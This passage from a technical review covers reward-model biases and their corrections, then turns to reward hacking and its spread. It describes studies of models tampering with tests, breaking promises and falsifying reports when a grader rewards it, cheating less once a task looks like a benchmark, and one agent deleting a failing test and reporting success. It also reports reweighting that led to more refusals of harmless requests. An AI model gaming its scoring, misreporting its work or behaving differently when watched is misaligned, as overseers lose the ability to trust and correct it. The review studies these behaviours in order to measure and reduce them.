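Further measurements could help decide between the explanations. The researchers measured stated confidence on trivia questions but trained the policy on general requests from a different dataset. Measuring confidence in answers to those requests, and how much the reward model rewarded it, would test the proposed mechanism directly. Testing smaller length penalties, or one fitted to the reward model's actual dependence on length, would show whether accuracy still falls when the correction isn't excessive.

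### Do real features offset each other?

Correcting one bias is most likely to strengthen another when the two features are negatively correlated. Lamparth and colleagues found such a correlation between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the researchers instead asked the models for a separate yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable relationship with length.

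A length penalty should therefore make responses that side with the user more common, at least at first, according to the covariance identity. The GRPO experiment showed no clear increase, but it measured a different kind of sycophancy: how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. The model gave up 65% of its correct answers before training, 58% after training without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one. None of the differences between penalties was statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original rate was already too high to rise much, but it could still have risen by up to 35 percentage points.

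## What have partial corrections achieved in trained language models?

Researchers have tried to correct reward models at every stage, from the preference data to the finished scores, most often for length bias. Some teams only scored a fixed set of answers with the corrected model. Others used it to pick the best of many answers or to train a policy, which tests how optimization affects the remaining bias.

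### Early corrections for length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues asked how much of the gain from reward training came from longer answers. They found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model.

One attempted remedy was to balance the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. According to a review by Lamparth and colleagues, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13 on one dataset, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On questions from Stack Exchange, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy won 57% of simulated comparisons with a policy trained the standard way. On a third dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy won just 44% of comparisons.

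*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that is pushed to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. The second output had almost no correlation with length on held-out preference data, and policies trained on it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Two other teams had less success with the method. In one team's test, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were a fifth shorter. In the other team's test, the ODIN policy did worse than the model before training, so that training run may simply have failed.

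*RRM* (Liu et al., 2024) added training comparisons that pair a prompt with answers written for other prompts. A long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question is still bad, so these pairs discourage the reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers and a formula adjusts for their length, a policy trained with the new reward model scored 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the old reward model, and wrote shorter answers. The formula only partly corrects for length. Asking one model for shorter or longer answers moved its adjusted score between 23% and 29%, which is too little to explain a gain of 19 points but enough to cast doubt on gains of one or two.

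A correction can also look more complete on the training data than on the policy's own outputs. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward implied by an ordinary DPO policy correlated weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's answers. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made answers shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the implied reward on the policies' answers in 11 of 12 penalized settings. At one setting of the KL penalty, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

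In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu and colleagues (2025) compared removing the whole length bonus with keeping part of it. When they removed it by balancing the data, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. That policy won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45%. Their method has two outputs like ODIN's, but it adds the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so an answer can still earn points for length when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation. This policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens instead of 261. Each result comes from a single training run.

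### Correcting a finished reward model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2024) corrected the scores without retraining the reward model. For each answer, the method estimates the typical score at that length by fitting a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the estimate from the answer's own score. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so it also removes any part of the length bonus that reflects real quality.

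Huang and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy on a standard test by 2.9 points, averaged over 33 reward models. Policies trained by DPO on the calibrated scores did about 7 to 9.5 points better on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval than policies trained on the original scores. The study did not track features such as confidence or sycophancy in the policies' answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited the reward model's internal activations instead. They calculated the average difference in last-layer activations between long and short answers to the same prompts. The correction removes the component of each answer's activations along this direction, which is called a linear probe. They also found that some recent reward models had come to favor short answers, apparently because their developers had filtered the training data too aggressively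 against length. Those models were less likely to prefer a wordy correct solution to a concise wrong one.

Lamparth and colleagues retested both methods on five reward models. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the probe. For each prompt, they drew 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after correction. They fitted the corrections on some prompts and tested them on others, consisting of 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 school math problems from GSM8K.

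Over all the AlpacaEval answers pooled together, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, where best-of-n makes its choice, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. These are the results on AlpacaEval for each model:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
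|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rate compares the answers picked after correction with those picked before it, so 50% means no change. Calibration reversed the correlation in all three Skywork models, left three of the five models with a larger correlation than before, and worsened the choices of two. The probe moved every correlation toward zero and improved the choices of four models.

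On the math problems, calibration lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The probe raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy by 3.6 points and hardly affected the rest.

The remaining correlation poorly predicted the outcome for individual models. Calibration reversed the correlation most strongly in the smallest Skywork model, yet that model's choices improved. The probe almost eliminated the correlation in the Allen Institute model but produced the worst result in the table. Most of the effects are small, and the win rate adjusts imperfectly for length. Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the calibration for each reward model or train a policy, so their results don't contradict the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO.

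### Why a pooled correlation can vanish

The pooled relationship between score and length mixes two others. Within a prompt, longer answers may score higher than shorter ones. Between prompts, those that draw long answers may also draw high or low scores. If w is the share of the variance in length that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, then

pooled slope = w · (slope within prompts) + (1 − w) · (slope between prompts).

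A linear correction that subtracts the pooled slope from every answer makes the pooled slope zero, but it leaves

remaining slope within prompts = (1 − w) · (slope within prompts − slope between prompts).

This is zero only if the two slopes were equal to begin with, or if prompts don't differ in their average answer length.

Suppose half the variance in answer length is among answers to the same prompt and half is between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, an extra 100 words raises the score by one point, but prompts whose answers average 100 words longer have average scores three points higher. The slope across all answers is then two points per 100 words. After a correction that removes this slope, each extra 100 words lowers an answer's score by one point relative to other answers to the same prompt. An audit of all the answers together would find no length bias, but training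 would favor short answers as strongly as it had favored long ones before the correction.

The correction can also create a bias where none existed. Harder math problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, which makes the slope of score against length negative across prompts. If length has no effect within prompts, the correction adds points for length. This fits the GSM8K results, where the four newer reward models' within-prompt correlations between score and length rose from between −0.024 and +0.030 before calibration to between +0.074 and +0.146 after it.

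Calibration changed the ranking of answers to the same prompt, which affects single-turn training, to remove score differences between prompts that have no effect on it. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the correction. The probe compares long and short answers to the same prompt, which is a similar safeguard and may be why it did better.

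### Changing the strength of a correction

Few experiments have varied the strength of a correction while training a policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so on math problems. Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, the critic, to predict how an answer will turn out. Li and colleagues trained a critic on about 560,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong, then froze it and used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty.

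The critic was biased toward short answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. To correct this, the researchers measured how the score changed with length among right answers and among wrong answers, then subtracted the average of the two patterns from the score. Measuring within each group preserves the legitimate part of the relationship between score and length, which exists because long answers are more often wrong.

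Four runs used the resulting score directly as the reward, with different amounts of correction. Li and colleagues measured a correction's strength by how much it varied among eight answers to the same problem, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The 56% run applied the full correction curve, so these percentages are not values of c. Accuracy is on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%:

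| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Answers became shorter with little or no correction and longer with a stronger one. The covariance identity predicts this if the correction turned a leftover penalty for length into a leftover bonus. Length might have stayed constant with a correction somewhere between 16% and 34%, but the researchers could find that point only by training policies.

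The run with the full correction reached the highest accuracy and then had the largest drop. By step 250, its answers stated the final result 68 times on average, up from about twice at the start, and almost all of them hit the length limit. The evidence is thin because each setting had only one run, the runs lasted between 87 and 257 steps, and a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

Li and colleagues stopped the drift by giving an answer one point if its corrected score exceeded a cutoff and nothing otherwise. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value, although the correction (91% on the same scale) was stronger than in any of the four runs above. Once an answer exceeds the cutoff, a higher score adds no reward, so a leftover length bias matters only for answers near the cutoff.

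The cutoff alone was not enough. In a run that used it without a length correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by about four points.

The stable runs also did not reach the high peak. On four tests, the pass/fail policy averaged 41.1%, compared with 40.0% before training and 41.8% for a policy trained with verified answers. Errors also kept accumulating slowly. The share of answers that passed exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point at the start and by about five points at step 300. The method suits math, where an answer is either right or wrong. For open-ended requests, a cutoff would not distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

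### Reweighting the training data

In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to fix this by changing how much each of 74,508 existing training pairs counts.

The evaluation used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In its Easy comparisons the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons the worse answer does. A reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on both.

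To choose the weights, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained 9-billion-parameter reward model. If the versions that fit a training pair well also do well on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. This is again a covariance, between the loss on a training pair and the loss on the benchmark. They calculated it for every pair, solved for weights that should worsen Easy accuracy and improve Hard accuracy, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

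Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so by this measure the correction removed about 62% of the style bias. The effect varied widely by subject, with the gap disappearing for chat questions and not changing for code. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

The correction also led the reward model to favor more unnecessary refusals. Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and should be answered rather than refused. When the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one, the original reward model scored it above the refusal 96% of the time, but the reweighted model did so only 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. The method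 had given these pairs little weight, or reversed them, because their preferred answers were long. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons. A more detailed set of targets almost eliminated the drop, but it closed only about a third of the overall gap between Easy and Hard and lowered the score on a separate benchmark by 4.3 points.

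Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models. A policy trained against the first one might have learned to refuse harmless requests, but nobody has tested this.

Better data can improve a reward model much more than reweighting old data. The Skywork Llama model in the table above, trained on 26 million selected preference pairs, scores 97.0% on Easy comparisons and 86.5% on Hard ones. Yet in the retest by Lamparth and colleagues, its scores had the strongest correlation with answer length within prompts among the four newer models. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an independent audit of the model, in which the auditors rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features tested, the model rewarded 10 that a leading language model judged to make answers worse, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

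### Corrections for sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use a covariance identity to explain why training amplifies agreement with false beliefs, and they trace the problem to preference labels. If labelers favor answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them, the reward model can learn a bonus for agreement, and training against it then makes the policy agree more often. They also derive the smallest correction that prevents this increase. It yields the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does.

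That policy results from subtracting the same number of points from every agreeing answer to a given prompt. The size of the penalty follows from the formula for the best policy. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by A/C, where A is the average of exp(λ r̂) over the reference policy's agreeing answers and C is the same average over its correcting answers. A penalty of

(1/λ) · log(A/C)

cancels this factor exactly. If A is smaller than C, agreement would not increase anyway and no penalty is necessary.

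In the earlier example, where agreeing answers got a bonus of half a point, the penalty needed is half a point at every λ, but in other cases it depends on λ. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves, and agreeing answers average 0.2 points lower but have a variance of 1.2 instead of 1. The penalty needed is then 0.1λ − 0.2. Below λ = 2 no correction is necessary, but at λ = 5 the penalty should be 0.3 points. In this case, a penalty fitted at one optimization strength is only a partial correction at a higher one.

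The correction keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level rather than reducing it. It also requires a reliable way to detect that a user's belief is false and that an answer agrees with it.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a simpler penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted a multiple of its output from the model's score. They then used best-of-n, with n up to 32, to choose feedback on poems. With one reward model, sycophancy rose with n under the original score but fell under the corrected one. With another, sycophancy already fell with n, and the correction lowered it further. Papadatos and Freedman reported no measure of the chosen feedback's quality, according to Lamparth and colleagues.

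### Which policies improved?

The evidence of improvement is strongest where people judged the answers. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), Shen and colleagues trained a small extra network to absorb the length bias, then removed that network before training the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to an uncorrected one in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. RRM, the DPO experiments with calibrated scores, and the prompt-dependent length bonus also produced better policies, but language models judged those. The pass/fail reward kept training stable and slightly improved accuracy.

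Policies did worse after length balancing in two experiments and after the DPO length penalty in one. In the best-of-64 retest, calibration made answers worse with two of five reward models, and the probe made them worse with one. Removing a length bonus entirely, or fitting a correction to pooled answers, could reverse the bias instead of shrinking it. A penalty can also leave other weaknesses in place. When Miao and colleagues (2025) retested a fixed length penalty on three language models, the policy's win rate still fell late in training. The policy had started producing overcautious refusals, which the penalty did not address.

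For many corrections, including reweighting, nobody has measured the effect on a policy. The same is true of the correction in ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that combines scores for several qualities. Its developers removed each score's correlation with verbosity before combining them, but this doesn't guarantee that the combined score is uncorrelated with verbosity. They tested the result only on fixed pairs of answers.

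## Can leftover reward errors change behavior on other tasks?

A coding model that gets full marks by tampering with its tests may have learned a trick that works only on those tests. It may also have learned to work out what the scoring rewards and do that, even when the developers wanted something else. A model that has learned this more general strategy could apply it to any other task.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

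The best-known evidence of such a spread comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They studied models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning of the kind that developers use for real products. These models then misbehaved more often on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest a reason: the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. (The grader is whatever scores the outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests.)

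Later safety training fixed the models' behavior on chat prompts but not on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. Testing the models only on chat prompts would therefore have made the problem look solved.

How the training prompt described the exploit also changed the result. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the prompt that the exploit is acceptable for this exercise. The model still learns to exploit the scoring, but doing so no longer violates the developers' instructions. Inoculation prompting changes the request so that the true reward R moves toward the measured reward r̂, whereas an ordinary correction moves r̂ toward R.

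Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization. They cite *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which warns that common remedies can hide misbehavior until a particular cue in the prompt triggers it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a related approach. Developers would accept that flawed training may produce some bad motivation, and would try to ensure in advance that it is a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking.

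### Testing whether a model follows its grader

When the scoring is right, a model that does good work because developers want it behaves the same as one that does it to score well. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models had learned about the scoring.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents says that the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. Neither style makes the code better. If each copy writes in the style that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users. The researchers call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much behavior differs between the two copies.

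The documents have to contrast the two preferences. In an early version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leadership wanted that style too, and adopted it.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. The tendency to side with the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

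They then tried a preference that matters more. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
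|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint, but multiplied them by 68 at the late one. Without documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

The o3 results show that reward-seeking grew during training, but they don't isolate the effect of exploiting a scoring error. A comparison using two models trained by Redwood Research comes closer to doing so. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems that they could pass by altering the tests, and both learned to do so. On short Python problems, the grader's supposed preference about lists shifted gpt-oss-120b's style by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi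 K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned more than that one trick. But short Python problems are close to the tasks on which the models learned to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave on less similar tasks, such as giving medical advice. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. In validation, the method also wrongly found that a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks, although the researchers suspect that the model had learned its role poorly.

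Models can also target reward models trained on human judgments. Højmark and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer and found that it then acted on those preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of that model for auditors to practice on. The replication exploits reward model biases and conceals that it does so. Both teams produced this behavior on purpose, so their models don't show how often ordinary training leads to it.

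The difference between a habit and reward-seeking matters to a developer who corrects one bias at a time. If an assistant pads its answers out of habit, removing the reward model's bonus for padding removes the reason for the habit. But if it pads them because it looks for whatever the reward model overrates, it would look for another bias once this one was corrected.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

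Training can spread a trait that earns no reward itself if the answers that show it tend to score higher. This follows from the covariance identity. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated it with a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait spread if it was positively correlated with quality and declined if the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread or decline.

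*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account of the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers checked this account on several reinforcement learning setups. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

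Training on many tasks can favor reward-seeking over tricks that each work on only one task, even if reward-seeking starts out much less likely. In a simple example, a training run has 1,200 updates, each of which adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of a strategy's weight if that strategy works on the current task. Reward-seeking works on every task but starts out 10,000 times less likely than each trick. If the run has a single task, both strategies gain 12, so reward-seeking stays 10,000 times less likely. If the same 1,200 updates are split equally among ten tasks, each trick gains only 1.2 while reward-seeking still gains 12, which makes reward-seeking about five times as likely as the trick on every task.

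*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to become dominant. The boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

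This argument assumes that what a model learns about graders on one task carries over to the next. If it doesn't, the model has to learn about the grader afresh on each task, and training on varied tasks gives reward-seeking no advantage. Reward-seeking may also be a worse strategy than a good trick, since a model that reasons about its grader can guess wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of the motivations that training might favor, and the others carry different risks.

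If the argument holds, developers' usual remedy for a narrow bad habit, adding tasks on which the habit fails, works less well against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well on these tasks as one that does what the developers intended.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they could say, when asked, that users wouldn't want this. A year later, according to Højmark and colleagues, METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it (Constantin, *Every frontier AI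 model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

Reports in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

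Gray Swan's figures compare models rather than track changes over time, but other tests give similar results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating, at least when developers work to prevent it.

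Low rates of misbehavior in tests are harder to interpret if models recognize the tests. Transformer, a news site, called GPT-6 Astra remarkably aware of being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after the researcher added a line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

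Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement may be real. On the researcher's own benchmark, its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But some of its cheating was hard to spot. The researcher at first thought the automatic grader had flagged several runs by mistake, then found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

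### Does the habit stay in test-like tasks?

Cheating might also matter less than it seems if a model cheats only on tasks that look like tests. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might reason about graders in a coding exercise that resembles its training, but try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat.

Some models may not even carry cheating from one coding problem to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce cheating, and suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize it across problems. In their fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models generalized cheating much more readily. The model whose response to the grader grew so much in the Højmark study,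 gpt-oss-120b, is a GPT-OSS model, so its results may overstate what happens in other model families.

Evidence from real work is less reassuring. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them, with evasion of monitoring about as common. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then listed the conversion as complete. These sessions don't show whether reward errors caused the behavior, and carelessness could explain part of it. But agentic coding is a major part of reinforcement learning and a major use of the finished models, so a habit confined to agentic coding could still affect many users.

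A model can also pick up cheating after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see one another's submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem where no earlier work was visible, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Correcting the score may therefore not stop an exploit from spreading if other agents can read it.

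### Would half as many flawed tasks do half as much harm?

No published experiment seems to have measured how much less the cheating would spread to other tasks if a developer repaired the scoring on half of the flawed tasks. Højmark and colleagues compared models that had learned to cheat with models that had not, and early checkpoints with late ones, but they did not vary the share of flawed tasks.

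The formula for the best policy gives a rough idea of what to expect if a model has one general disposition for all tasks. Let 0.1% of its behavior be reward-seeking at the start. Reward-seeking earns one extra point on each flawed task and the same score as honest work on the rest, so training multiplies its odds by exp(λm), where m is the share of flawed tasks. The last column adds a loss of 0.05 points on every sound task, for instance because the model sometimes tries an exploit that no longer works:

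| Share of flawed tasks (m) | Reward-seeking at λ = 50 | At λ = 100 | At λ = 50, with the small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | almost 100% | 75% |
| 10% | 13% | 96% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Repairing flawed tasks doesn't reduce reward-seeking proportionally. At λ = 50, cutting flawed tasks from 10% to 5% removes about nine tenths of the reward-seeking, but at λ = 100 the same repair still leaves 13%. As with the bonus for agreement, doubling λ cancels the benefit of halving the share of flawed tasks. Repairs don't reduce reward-seeking in the two middle columns, because honest work earns no more reward there. With the small loss, reward-seeking declines once fewer than about 5% of tasks are flawed. Developers may therefore gain more from penalizing failed exploits, or from confining what a model learns from detected exploits, than the number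 of repaired tasks suggests.

The calculation treats all flawed tasks alike, but developers will usually repair the obvious flaws first. The remaining flaws may be ones that a model can exploit only by working out how the grader operates, and such flaws reinforce reward-seeking more than simple tricks. An experiment would have to vary the number of flawed tasks and how hard the flaws are to find, keep the amount of training the same, and test the models on tasks unrelated to the flawed ones.

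## Can the remaining errors be found or contained during training?

Developers can repair a flawed task or subtract an undeserved bonus only after they find the error, and training keeps producing answers that nobody has checked. Econometricians can correct an average with a small set of trusted labels, and the method also works during training if the labels come from the policy's current answers. Developers can try to limit how much the policy gains from errors that nobody finds.

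### Correcting an average with a few trusted labels

Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 of an assistant's answers an average score of 7.2 out of 10. Experts grade another 200 answers from the same policy, and on these the reward model's scores are 0.9 points too high on average. Subtracting the error gives an estimated true average of 6.3. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method:

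estimate = average r̂ over the unlabeled answers − average (r̂ − R) over the labeled answers.

The first average centers on the true reward plus the average error, and the second centers on the average error alone, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the error. This requires no assumption about the reward model, so its errors can be large and depend on length or tone. But both sets of answers must come from the same distribution.

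Using the scores also reduces the number of expert grades needed for a given precision. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores 2.1 and the errors 0.8. The 200 expert grades alone would give the average to within ±0.28 points, with 95% confidence. Combining them with the scores narrows this to ±0.12, which would take about 1,100 grades without the scores. In an analysis of protein structure, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 316 labels to detect an association instead of 799. They needed 764 instead of 900 in a study of gene expression, where the predictions were less accurate. Treating the predictions as correct gave a confidence interval that missed the true value in every application they tried.

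The same correction works for a slope. In the pay example, better-educated workers overstated their pay, which raised the estimated value of a year of schooling from $50 to $60. A researcher with accurate records for a random subset of workers can regress the reporting error on schooling, get a slope of about $10, and subtract it. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) recommend this correction to economists who use language models to label texts. They found that changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the sign of the estimated link between financial headlines and stock returns.

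They tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress. Trained people had already sorted the bills by topic. Each simulation drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, while the corrected ones were reliably unbiased. The corrected estimates also had a lower mean squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The results were similar with only 125 labels.

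Labelers need not check every kind of answer at the same rate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, let researchers choose each document's probability of getting an expert label, provided they know it and it is above zero. The method replaces each outcome with

prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of labeling,

and leaves out the second term if no expert labeled the document. Suppose a good answer, worth 1, has a predicted value of 0.6 and a 10% chance of an expert label. It counts as 4.6 if an expert labels it and as 0.6 otherwise, which averages exactly 1. Developers could therefore check the highest-scoring answers more often without biasing the overall estimate.

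The correction is still necessary when labels are highly accurate. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Why a moving policy needs fresh labels

Return to the assistant that pads its answers, with R = q − 0.1p² and r̂ = q + p. Under the reference policy, the average score is zero and the average true reward is −0.1, because some answers already have more or less padding than readers like. Labels from that policy correctly show that the scores are 0.1 too high on average. If a developer keeps subtracting 0.1 as training proceeds, the estimates go badly wrong:

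| λ | Measured reward | Corrected with old labels | Corrected with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.9 | −0.1 |

The old labels were accurate, but they measured the error on answers the policy no longer gives. Egami and colleagues explicitly state that their method doesn't cover this situation, where the target documents are unavailable during labeling.

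Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction for a changed distribution. If the mix of inputs changes but the true outcome for each input stays the same, researchers can weight each labeled example by how much more or less common it has become. This correction seems well suited to reward models, because an answer's true reward doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, and developers can calculate the answer's probability under both the old and new policies.

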